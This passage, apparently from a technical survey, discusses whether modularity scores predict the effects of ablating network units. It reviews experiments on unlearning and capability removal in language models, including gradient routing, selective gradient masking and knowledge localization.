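In this example x consists of the two factors, so H(x|s1) is the uncertainty about s2 that remains once s1 is known, which is 0.469 bits. Preserving s2 completely means keeping at least 1 bit, so at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about s1 must remain. If the factors were independent, H(x|s1) would be 1 bit and the bound would be zero.

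Erasing every trace of s1 would damage the other capability. By the same bound, at most 0.469 of the original 1.469 bits can survive. A network with no information about s1 must report "yes" for s2 equally often whether s1 is "yes" or "no", but s2 is "yes" in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Whatever that rate is, the network's average accuracy for s2 can't exceed 60%.

The best reply is that substituting s2 for s1 is not the same as detecting s1. The substitute is wrong whenever the factors differ, and on recombined data, where the factors are independent, it is right only half the time. A developer should therefore judge the deletion on recombined data. But this doesn't help if the correlation also holds wherever the network will run. A substitute that is right 90% of the time may then be good enough for someone who wants the deleted capability, and the developer has to decide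 how much of s2 to give up.

### Information the network does not use

Suppose a network has a layer with one unit for s1 and one for s2, and also a direct connection from its input to its output. If the network outputs s1 through the direct connection and nothing uses the layer's s1 unit, deleting that unit has no effect. The layer still gets a perfect score on every metric, including DCI, because the tester supplies DCI's predictor, which can use any unit in the layer.

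Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a trained network. They taught a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, along with a summary token from which it produces the answer. Huang and Chang used two tests:

- To find out what a token contained, they trained a linear probe to predict the count from it.
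- To find out whether the network used it, they replaced the token with the corresponding token from an image with a different count, and checked whether the answer changed. This is called activation patching.

In the final layers, probes on the shape tokens were more than 90% accurate, but replacing those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet replacing a single token could change the answer from one to two. A developer who chose layers by probe accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

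The final-layer replacements may have failed partly because other tokens also held the count, which would be redundancy rather than disuse. Huang and Chang replaced at most a few tokens at a time, so their experiment does not fully exclude this. But redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a standard vision transformer reads only the summary token after the last layer, so the other tokens can't affect the answer.

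Neuroscientists know the problem as "decoding from the retina". As *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains, a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but this doesn't mean that the retina recognises objects. Using only simple predictors makes such errors less likely, but it would not have prevented the error in Huang and Chang's case, because their probes were linear. To find out whether a network uses a unit, a tester has to change the unit and observe the output.

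### Other computations that need the unit

A unit can be perfectly modular and still support a capability unrelated to its factor. Suppose unit 1 equals 2 when s1 is "yes" and 1 when it is "no", and unit 2 copies s2. The network outputs "yes" for s1 if unit 1 is above 1.5, and "yes" for s2 if unit 1 plus three times unit 2 is above 3.5.

| Unit 1 | Sum when s2 is "no" | Sum when s2 is "yes" | Report on s2 |
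|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | correct |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 3 | always "no" |
| Set to its average, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | correct |

The report on s2 uses unit 1 as a constant offset. The unit must be above 0.5, but it doesn't matter whether its value is 1 or 2. Setting the unit to 0 therefore destroys both capabilities, while setting it to its average destroys only the report on s1.

The usual remedy is to ablate the unit without setting it to zero. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists several alternatives, including the unit's average, added noise, and the unit's value on another input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses values from another input because zero can lie outside a unit's natural range. The choice doesn't always matter much. Amjad and colleagues mostly used zero, and found only a few cases in which averages did slightly less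 damage.

Hu and colleagues also describe experiments on songbirds which show that suddenly ablating a brain region can make its role seem larger than it is. Silencing one region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but when researchers destroyed the region permanently, the birds soon recovered their song. This happens because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals.

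Deleting a unit damages any other capability that needs its factor, whatever value replaces the unit. If the network must also report whether s1 and s2 match, deleting the s1 unit reduces that report to guessing, even though every unit encodes a single factor. Modularity describes how units relate to factors, but many capabilities may use the same factor. A developer therefore needs to know which other capabilities depend on a factor before deleting its unit.

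### Inputs outside the evaluation data

Suppose the network handles English and French texts. Unit 1 copies s1 on English texts only, and unit 3 copies it on French texts only. The network outputs "yes" if either unit is on. If the evaluation data are all in English, unit 3 never fires, and the usual rule for inactive units removes it before scoring. Unit 1 gets a perfect score, and disabling it removes the capability completely on English texts, but the capability remains on French texts because unit 3 still works there.

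Missing combinations of factors create the same risk, as the "s1 and not s2" unit showed. Ablation on the same data doesn't solve the problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports claims about its effect across the inputs tested, such as an average change in the output. To claim more, a tester has to deliberately vary the language, format and subject of the inputs. Even then, a finite test can't rule out a backup that responds only to some untested input.

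### A factor is not a capability

A factor is a property of inputs, such as whether a question is about chemistry. A capability is something the model does, such as answering chemistry questions correctly. A unit may track the subject of a question perfectly while the knowledge needed to answer it is stored elsewhere in the model.

For example, suppose a small network receives two random bits, a and b, and a request bit, t. It should output whether a and b differ when t is 1, and repeat a when t is 0. Three units copy t, a and b, and a fourth computes whether a and b differ. The network outputs the fourth unit's value if the t unit is on, and the a unit's value otherwise.

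The t unit is perfectly modular for the factor "this is a request for a comparison". Setting it to 0 makes the network repeat a every time, so its accuracy on comparisons drops to 50% while its accuracy on repetition stays at 100%. The network keeps its ability to compare, even though a clean deletion would produce the same accuracies, because the t unit is only a switch and the fourth unit still makes the comparison. Replacing the t unit with a constant signal of 1 restores perfect comparisons, although the network can then no longer repeat a when asked.

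Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that even a complete set of ablations can suggest the wrong function. They simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time, recording whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and the pattern is unlikely to hold for other games, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Units in a model that seem specific to one capability may likewise be necessary for capabilities nobody tested.

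The distinction between a factor and a capability hardly matters when the capability is simply to detect the factor. If the task is to recognise an object's colour, for example, the colour label is also the correct answer, so a modularity score at least measures the right variable.

### What high and low scores do support

A high score is a good reason to hypothesize about where to ablate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied image classifiers, including one that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Disabling a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

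Zhou and colleagues found that, across units, class selectivity predicted the largest damage to any one class well but predicted overall damage poorly. Class selectivity compares a unit's average activity on one class with its average on the others, so it isn't one of the modularity scores, but it is used to answer a similar question.

Other image models give similar results. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, disabled units tuned to particular categories, such as faces or scenes, and found selective and separable losses of recognition. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the most face-selective tenth of the units in an image encoder impaired face recognition, and face recognition did not depend on the units selective for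 other categories. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that disabling a class-selective unit sometimes impairs recognition of a different class.

Scores are more useful for comparing units within a layer than across layers. In networks whose units can't output negative values, Amjad and colleagues found that disabling the units with the most information about the class usually did more damage than disabling random units from the same layer. When they ranked the units of all layers together, this relation disappeared or reversed. Individual units in early layers carried little information about the class, but later layers could not work without them.

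A low score does not by itself show that a capability can't be deleted. When the factors agree 90% of the time, even a perfect encoder has an InfoM of only 0.31, so the tester should first compute a conditional score or use recombined data. If the score is still low, single units may mix the factors while the capabilities are separable along other axes.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this in recurrent networks trained on several tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers looked for a **double dissociation**, in which disabling one part of the network impairs only the first task and disabling another part impairs only the second. They scored the strength of the dissociation with an index.

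| Parts disabled | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of axes after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of axes after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the networks that used the tanh function to turn each unit's input into its activity, no grouping based on single units separated the tasks, but a change of axes separated them fairly well. So even when the score for units is low, a developer may still be able to delete a capability by disabling directions instead of units.

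### What a certificate would need

Certifying that a capability can be deleted requires measuring what happens when the units are disabled. An **ablation-effect matrix** is a natural way to record the results, with a row for each group of units, a column for each capability, and the loss of accuracy in each cell. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites two requirements for such interventions. They must be complete, which means they cause a large loss in the target capability, and selective, which means they cause little or no loss in the others.

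*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used a similar design for image classifiers. It disabled groups of units, recorded the loss for each class, and measured how specialised each group was by the range from the smallest loss to the largest. It also compared the results with those for random groups, a control that a certificate should include.

The following two-by-two case is an illustration with a constructed network, not an experiment. Let "yes" be +1 and "no" be −1, and let unit z1 copy s1 and unit z2 copy s2. The network was trained on data with 90% agreement, so its report of each factor also relies a little on the other unit:

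- report of s1: "yes" if 2z1 + z2 is positive
- report of s2: "yes" if 2z2 + z1 is positive

Both reports are always correct in the intact network. Disabling a unit means setting it to 0, which is also its average. The matrix shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when a unit is disabled, on the original data and on recombined data with independent factors.

| Disabled | s1, original | s2, original | s1, recombined | s2, recombined |
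|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

On the original data, disabling z1 seems to do little, because the report of s1 can still be based on z2, which makes it right 90% of the time. On recombined data, the same ablation reduces the report of s1 to chance accuracy without harming the report of s2. A tester who used only the original data would have wrongly concluded that the deletion failed.

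A matrix that tests groups one at a time still can't reveal duplicates. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, warn that even double dissociations can mislead, because brain regions interact. For example, damage to a second region can partly restore vision lost through damage to the first. They argue that, strictly, one must test every combination of intact and damaged regions, which is 256 combinations for eight regions.

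The Shapley value summarises the results as each region's average contribution over every order in which the regions could be added. If two units are copies of one factor, disabling either one alone loses nothing and disabling both loses 50 points, so each has a Shapley value of 25. This identifies both units as important, but a developer still needs the result of disabling the whole set that is to be deleted.

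The last step is to retrain the network briefly and check whether the capability returns. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses ablation followed by retraining to measure how much individual weights matter. In the illustration, suppose a second network has an extra unit that copies s1 but whose output is unused. Its matrix is identical to the first network's. If the tester disables z1 in both networks and retrains only the output weights on recombined data, the second network learns to use the spare copy and returns to 100%, while the first stays at 50%.

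Retraining the whole network is a harder test to interpret, because almost any network can learn s1 again from its inputs given enough examples. The tester therefore needs a comparison, such as a similar network that never learned s1. If the ablated network needs about as many examples as the comparison network to reach the same accuracy, the deletion left little that was useful for relearning. If it needs far fewer, much of the capability survived the deletion.

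Retraining can also indicate that a deletion was more selective than the matrix suggested. If losses in other capabilities disappear after a little training on data that give no practice in the deleted capability, they probably came from the disturbance, as in the songbirds.

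## Experiments on separation and removal in language models

If a model keeps one subject apart from the others, removing that subject should do less damage elsewhere. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this on six language models that differed in how far they separated biology from other subjects. They applied three **unlearning** methods, which retrain a finished model to remove particular knowledge. With two of the methods, the least separated model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models did for the same loss of biology knowledge. With the third, it lost 1.3 times as much.

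### Six models with graded separation

Each model had 254 million parameters and was trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wybitul and colleagues sorted the articles by an automatic classifier's topic labels into biology (3.7% of the tokens), related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. To create the separation, they used selective gradient masking, which steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small set of reserved units. They trained one model without it and the other five with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training steps, or for all of them.

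To compare two groups of articles, they took 1,024 test passages from the groups and recorded the hidden states of the model's final layer, a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. They averaged these lists over each passage and scaled the result to length 1. Every passage is then a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and each group of articles is a cloud of points. Three measures describe how far apart two clouds are:

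- **The variance entanglement score** compares the spread within the clouds with the separation between them. A lower score means more separation.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** starts from a similarity between points that shrinks with distance. It adds the average similarity within each cloud and subtracts twice the average similarity between the clouds. The result is zero, apart from sampling error, if both clouds have the same distribution.
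- **The sliced Wasserstein distance** projects both clouds onto a random direction, sorts each cloud's values, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. It then averages over many directions, 512 in this case.

By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to a smooth series. The training did not target the distance between the related subjects and everything else, but that distance also grew, by a quarter to a third as much.

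These measures depend on the distances between points, not on what single units encode. Rotating the axes preserves those distances, so it leaves the measures unchanged apart from small effects of the random directions, but it can make every unit of a modular code mixed-selective. Two clouds can also be far apart when most of the code is shared. Suppose one unit has a large positive value on biology passages and a large negative value on all others, while every other unit behaves the same way on both. The clouds are well separated, but deleting biology would still interfere with units that all subjects use.

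Of the three unlearning methods, weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology articles worse and other articles better, with most weight on the biology tokens it predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the other articles while pushing all the weights away from their original values, so the model loses whatever this training doesn't reinforce. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the hidden states of a middle layer in random directions on biology passages and holds them in place on other passages.

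Wybitul and colleagues measured damage as the increase in loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They compared the models when the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a third. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the least separated model than in the most separated ones.

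| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times, errors overlap | same order, errors overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The fourfold difference under RMU matters less in practice, because RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to unrelated subjects as weight divergence did. The model with 20% masked training was also an exception to the pattern under RMU, because it did as well as the most separated models.

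Wybitul and colleagues ran every unlearning configuration with five random seeds but trained only one model at each level of separation, so their error estimates leave out variation between training runs. They also acknowledge that their training may have changed more than separation. The extent of any other changes depends on how the masking works.

### Building the separation during training

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked some of these adjustments based on the example's content, so that chosen data would change only chosen parts of the network.

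Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that encodes handwritten digits in 32 numbers. Training on images of the digits 0 to 4 could adjust only how the top half of the code was computed, and training on images of 5 to 9 only the bottom half. They then trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone. It reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Such a decoder tests whether information about a factor remains outside the units that should hold it.

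The method for language models has three steps, called expand, route and ablate. It adds new units to some layers, directs the learning from selected tokens into those units, and deletes the units after training. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. After the deletion, a short round of training on other stories repaired some of the damage.

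An alternative is to filter the unwanted stories out of the training data. When all of those stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. When only some were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. Cloud and colleagues explain this by **absorption**: units that have learned from labelled stories also become active on similar unlabelled ones and reduce the errors there, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

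Absorption can also make a unit less specific. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning for the word "California" into a single unit. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that unit included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. If each state were treated as a separate factor, the unit would be mixed-selective, even though its training targeted only California.

A test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model shows why an ablation result alone can be misleading. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 units in each of eight layers. The table gives the increase in loss after they deleted those units, and again after they briefly trained the model on general text and then on two virology examples.

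| Test text | After ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General educational text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The ablation alone harmed performance on general text more than on virology text. A little training then repaired most of the general damage but less of the virology damage. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly changed the virology result, so the damage extended beyond those words.

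### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method into the one that Wybitul and colleagues later used. For a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it works as follows:

1. In each of the 16 layers, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.
2. On biology articles, run the whole model but adjust only the reserved weights.
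3. On a random tenth of the other articles, set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On all remaining articles, train as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Step 2 keeps labelled biology out of the rest of the model, and step 3 discourages other computations from relying on the reserved units. The method therefore builds in two of the conditions for safe deletion instead of inferring them from a score. Wybitul and colleagues left out step 5 because they wanted to test other removal methods on separated models.

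Shilov and colleagues compared the ablated model with two filtered ones. The weak filter removed biology articles from the training data, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Because changes in loss are hard to interpret, they converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have matched the result with 38% less training compute. Negative values are gains, which arose because the filtered models were trained on more articles about other subjects in place of the removed ones.

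| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking and ablation | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged related subjects less than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that reduced general knowledge. The biology column exaggerates the effect of ablation, because the model never learned most of the missing biology. Before ablation it already had a penalty of 85%, meaning an ordinary model could match its biology with 15% of the compute.

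A looser version of the masking let training on biology articles also adjust some shared weights. Its biology penalty rose from 30% before ablation to 88% afterwards. This is better evidence that a developer can train a capability and then delete it, although the ablated model retained more biology than the filtered models did.

**Mislabelled data.** To control the labelling errors exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no Spanish label and could adjust the whole model. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The lasting effect was therefore equivalent to learning from about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have learned from all of it.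 In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, this leakage was at most 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, which is encouraging for large models, but the trend covers only sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also retrained the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until the biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

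| Removal method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Masking and ablation | 350 |

The filtered models are a suitable comparison for relearning because they had learned little biology, and the ablated model took about as long as they did. It might have relearned slowly because it was weaker in general, so Shilov and colleagues also started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were equally weak on general knowledge. The ablated model still took about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

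All these results are based on prediction loss in small models. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether a model could still carry out biological tasks, because models of this size perform too poorly on them for the results to be meaningful.

Judging from the method, the six models of Wybitul and colleagues also differ in two other ways. Masked training moves the clouds apart and also collects biology knowledge in a few reserved units, so the unlearning methods may have benefited from the location of the knowledge rather than the separation. The most heavily masked models had probably also learned less biology before unlearning, so the same increase in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training makes later unlearning less damaging. The design doesn't isolate shared structure as the cause of the damage, although Wybitul and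 colleagues call the result direct evidence that it is.

### Finding where an existing model stores knowledge

Once a model is trained, its developer cannot choose where its knowledge is stored and has to locate it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) cites evidence that current ways of locating knowledge are of little help. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) found that the success of unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the weights that such methods select. This may be because location does not matter or because the methods pick the wrong weights.

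Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that it matters how one looks. They changed facts in three language models with seven to nine billion parameters, for example by training a model to name the wrong sport for certain athletes. They allowed the training to change only selected parts of the model, and chose those parts in two ways:

- **Output tracing** selects the parts whose activity has the largest effect on the model's answer.
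- **Fact lookup** selects the layers that first add the fact to the model's internal description of the athlete. To find them, Guo and colleagues trained a probe for the sport at each layer and picked the layers where its accuracy rose quickly.

Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question took a different form, such as multiple choice, and when Guo and colleagues retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, probably because tracing tends to select the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer, and another route to the answer can bypass these parts.

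In Huang and Chang's vision experiment, high probe accuracy was a poor guide to where an intervention would work. Guo and colleagues used the rise in accuracy from layer to layer, which indicates where information enters rather than where it is available. Measuring what a layer carries can therefore help to choose a target. But the intervention here was retraining targeted at whole layers, so the results do not show that single units are separable.

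Testing whether existing methods pick the wrong weights requires knowing the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues therefore controlled which weights could change as they continued training two language models, with one and seven billion parameters, on invented personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The task was then to remove the details about people in three groups from each model and keep those about people in the other three.

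Precision here is the probability that a random weight from the correct set shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of the three existing methods, scored only 0.515, although it made the model forget almost as well as an ideal method that was given the correct weights. The ideal method scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights.

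The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models again on details of other people and asked up to 200 times for each forgotten address. The ideal method leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two methods leaked large parts of the set. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the ideal method, and one of the weaker methods leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

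So location can matter, and existing methods largely fail to find it. But information can have a known location without being confined to particular units. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random, so a unit with 2,000 incoming weights would have about 100 from each group. The ideal method worked well even though no unit belonged to a single group of people. A low modularity score would therefore not have ruled out clean removal by changing weights, but deleting whole units would have damaged all six groups.

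### Steering features that look separate

Mueller and colleagues come closest to testing whether a disentanglement score predicts the effect of an intervention. Their sparse-autoencoder features for voice, tense, sentiment and topic had scored high on DCI disentanglement, so they predicted that changing a feature would affect only its own concept.

For each concept value, such as "positive" or "science", they chose the feature that correlated with it most. They set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data and used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the evidence for each concept value changed. **Selectivity** is the size of the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. The table gives the averages when the correlation between two concept values in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9.

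| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The four concepts have eleven values in total, so a feature that moved all of them equally would score about 0.13. The features scored higher than that, but their selectivity was still poor. With eight values outside the target concept, a selectivity of 0.29 means the average side effect was 43% as large as the intended effect, and even a selectivity of 0.84 means it was 15% as large. Higher correlation in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity, so correlation between concepts can't be the main reason it was low.

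Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. This shows that the features do not interact, but it does not show that they are independent. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and topic by 1, while another raises topic by 2 and sentiment by 1. Together they raise both by 3, as addition predicts, yet neither feature is selective.

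The experiment shows that a high average DCI score does not guarantee selective steering. It is weaker evidence about deletion, because setting a feature to five times its maximum is a far larger change than setting it to zero and may cause side effects that an ablation would not. The DCI score describes all the features together, whereas the steering used only one feature for each concept value. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output.

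### Single units and the damage from deleting them

A more direct test would score each unit, delete it, and check whether the score predicted the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in image classifiers with a simpler score, class selectivity:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes) / (highest class average + average over other classes)

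A unit with an average activity of 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

When Morcos and colleagues deleted single units, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much the overall loss rose. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small colour photographs, where deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. A unit's mutual information with the class was generally a poor predictor too.

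Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales the activity of units, made units less selective and networks more robust to deletions. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might not be necessary for good performance and might even be harmful.

Later work narrowed this conclusion. Selectivity was a better guide to the effect of deleting a unit when Zhou and colleagues measured damage to single classes, and when Amjad and colleagues compared units within one layer of some networks. The kind of selectivity also matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting units tuned to edge orientation did more damage than deleting less tuned ones.

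Deleting units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. A network can therefore perform well without class-selective units, and a low single-unit score is not evidence that it lacks the capability.

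Morcos and colleagues used mutual information, which is also used to compute MIG and InfoM. But they treated the class as one factor with many values. A unit can't mix factors when there is only one, so their test measures how much information a unit carries about the class, not how well it isolates one factor from others.

None of these experiments compares MIG, InfoM or CInfoM scores with the damage caused by deleting the scored units, and Mueller and colleagues compared DCI only with the results of steering. The models of Wybitul and colleagues would suit such a test because their reserved units are known and easy to switch off, but the topic labels would need to change first. Each article has exactly one topic, so knowing whether it belongs to each of the other topics determines whether it belongs to the remaining one, and CInfoM would be undefined. A tester would have to let an article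 count as both biology and medicine, for example by using the classifier's separate score for each topic.
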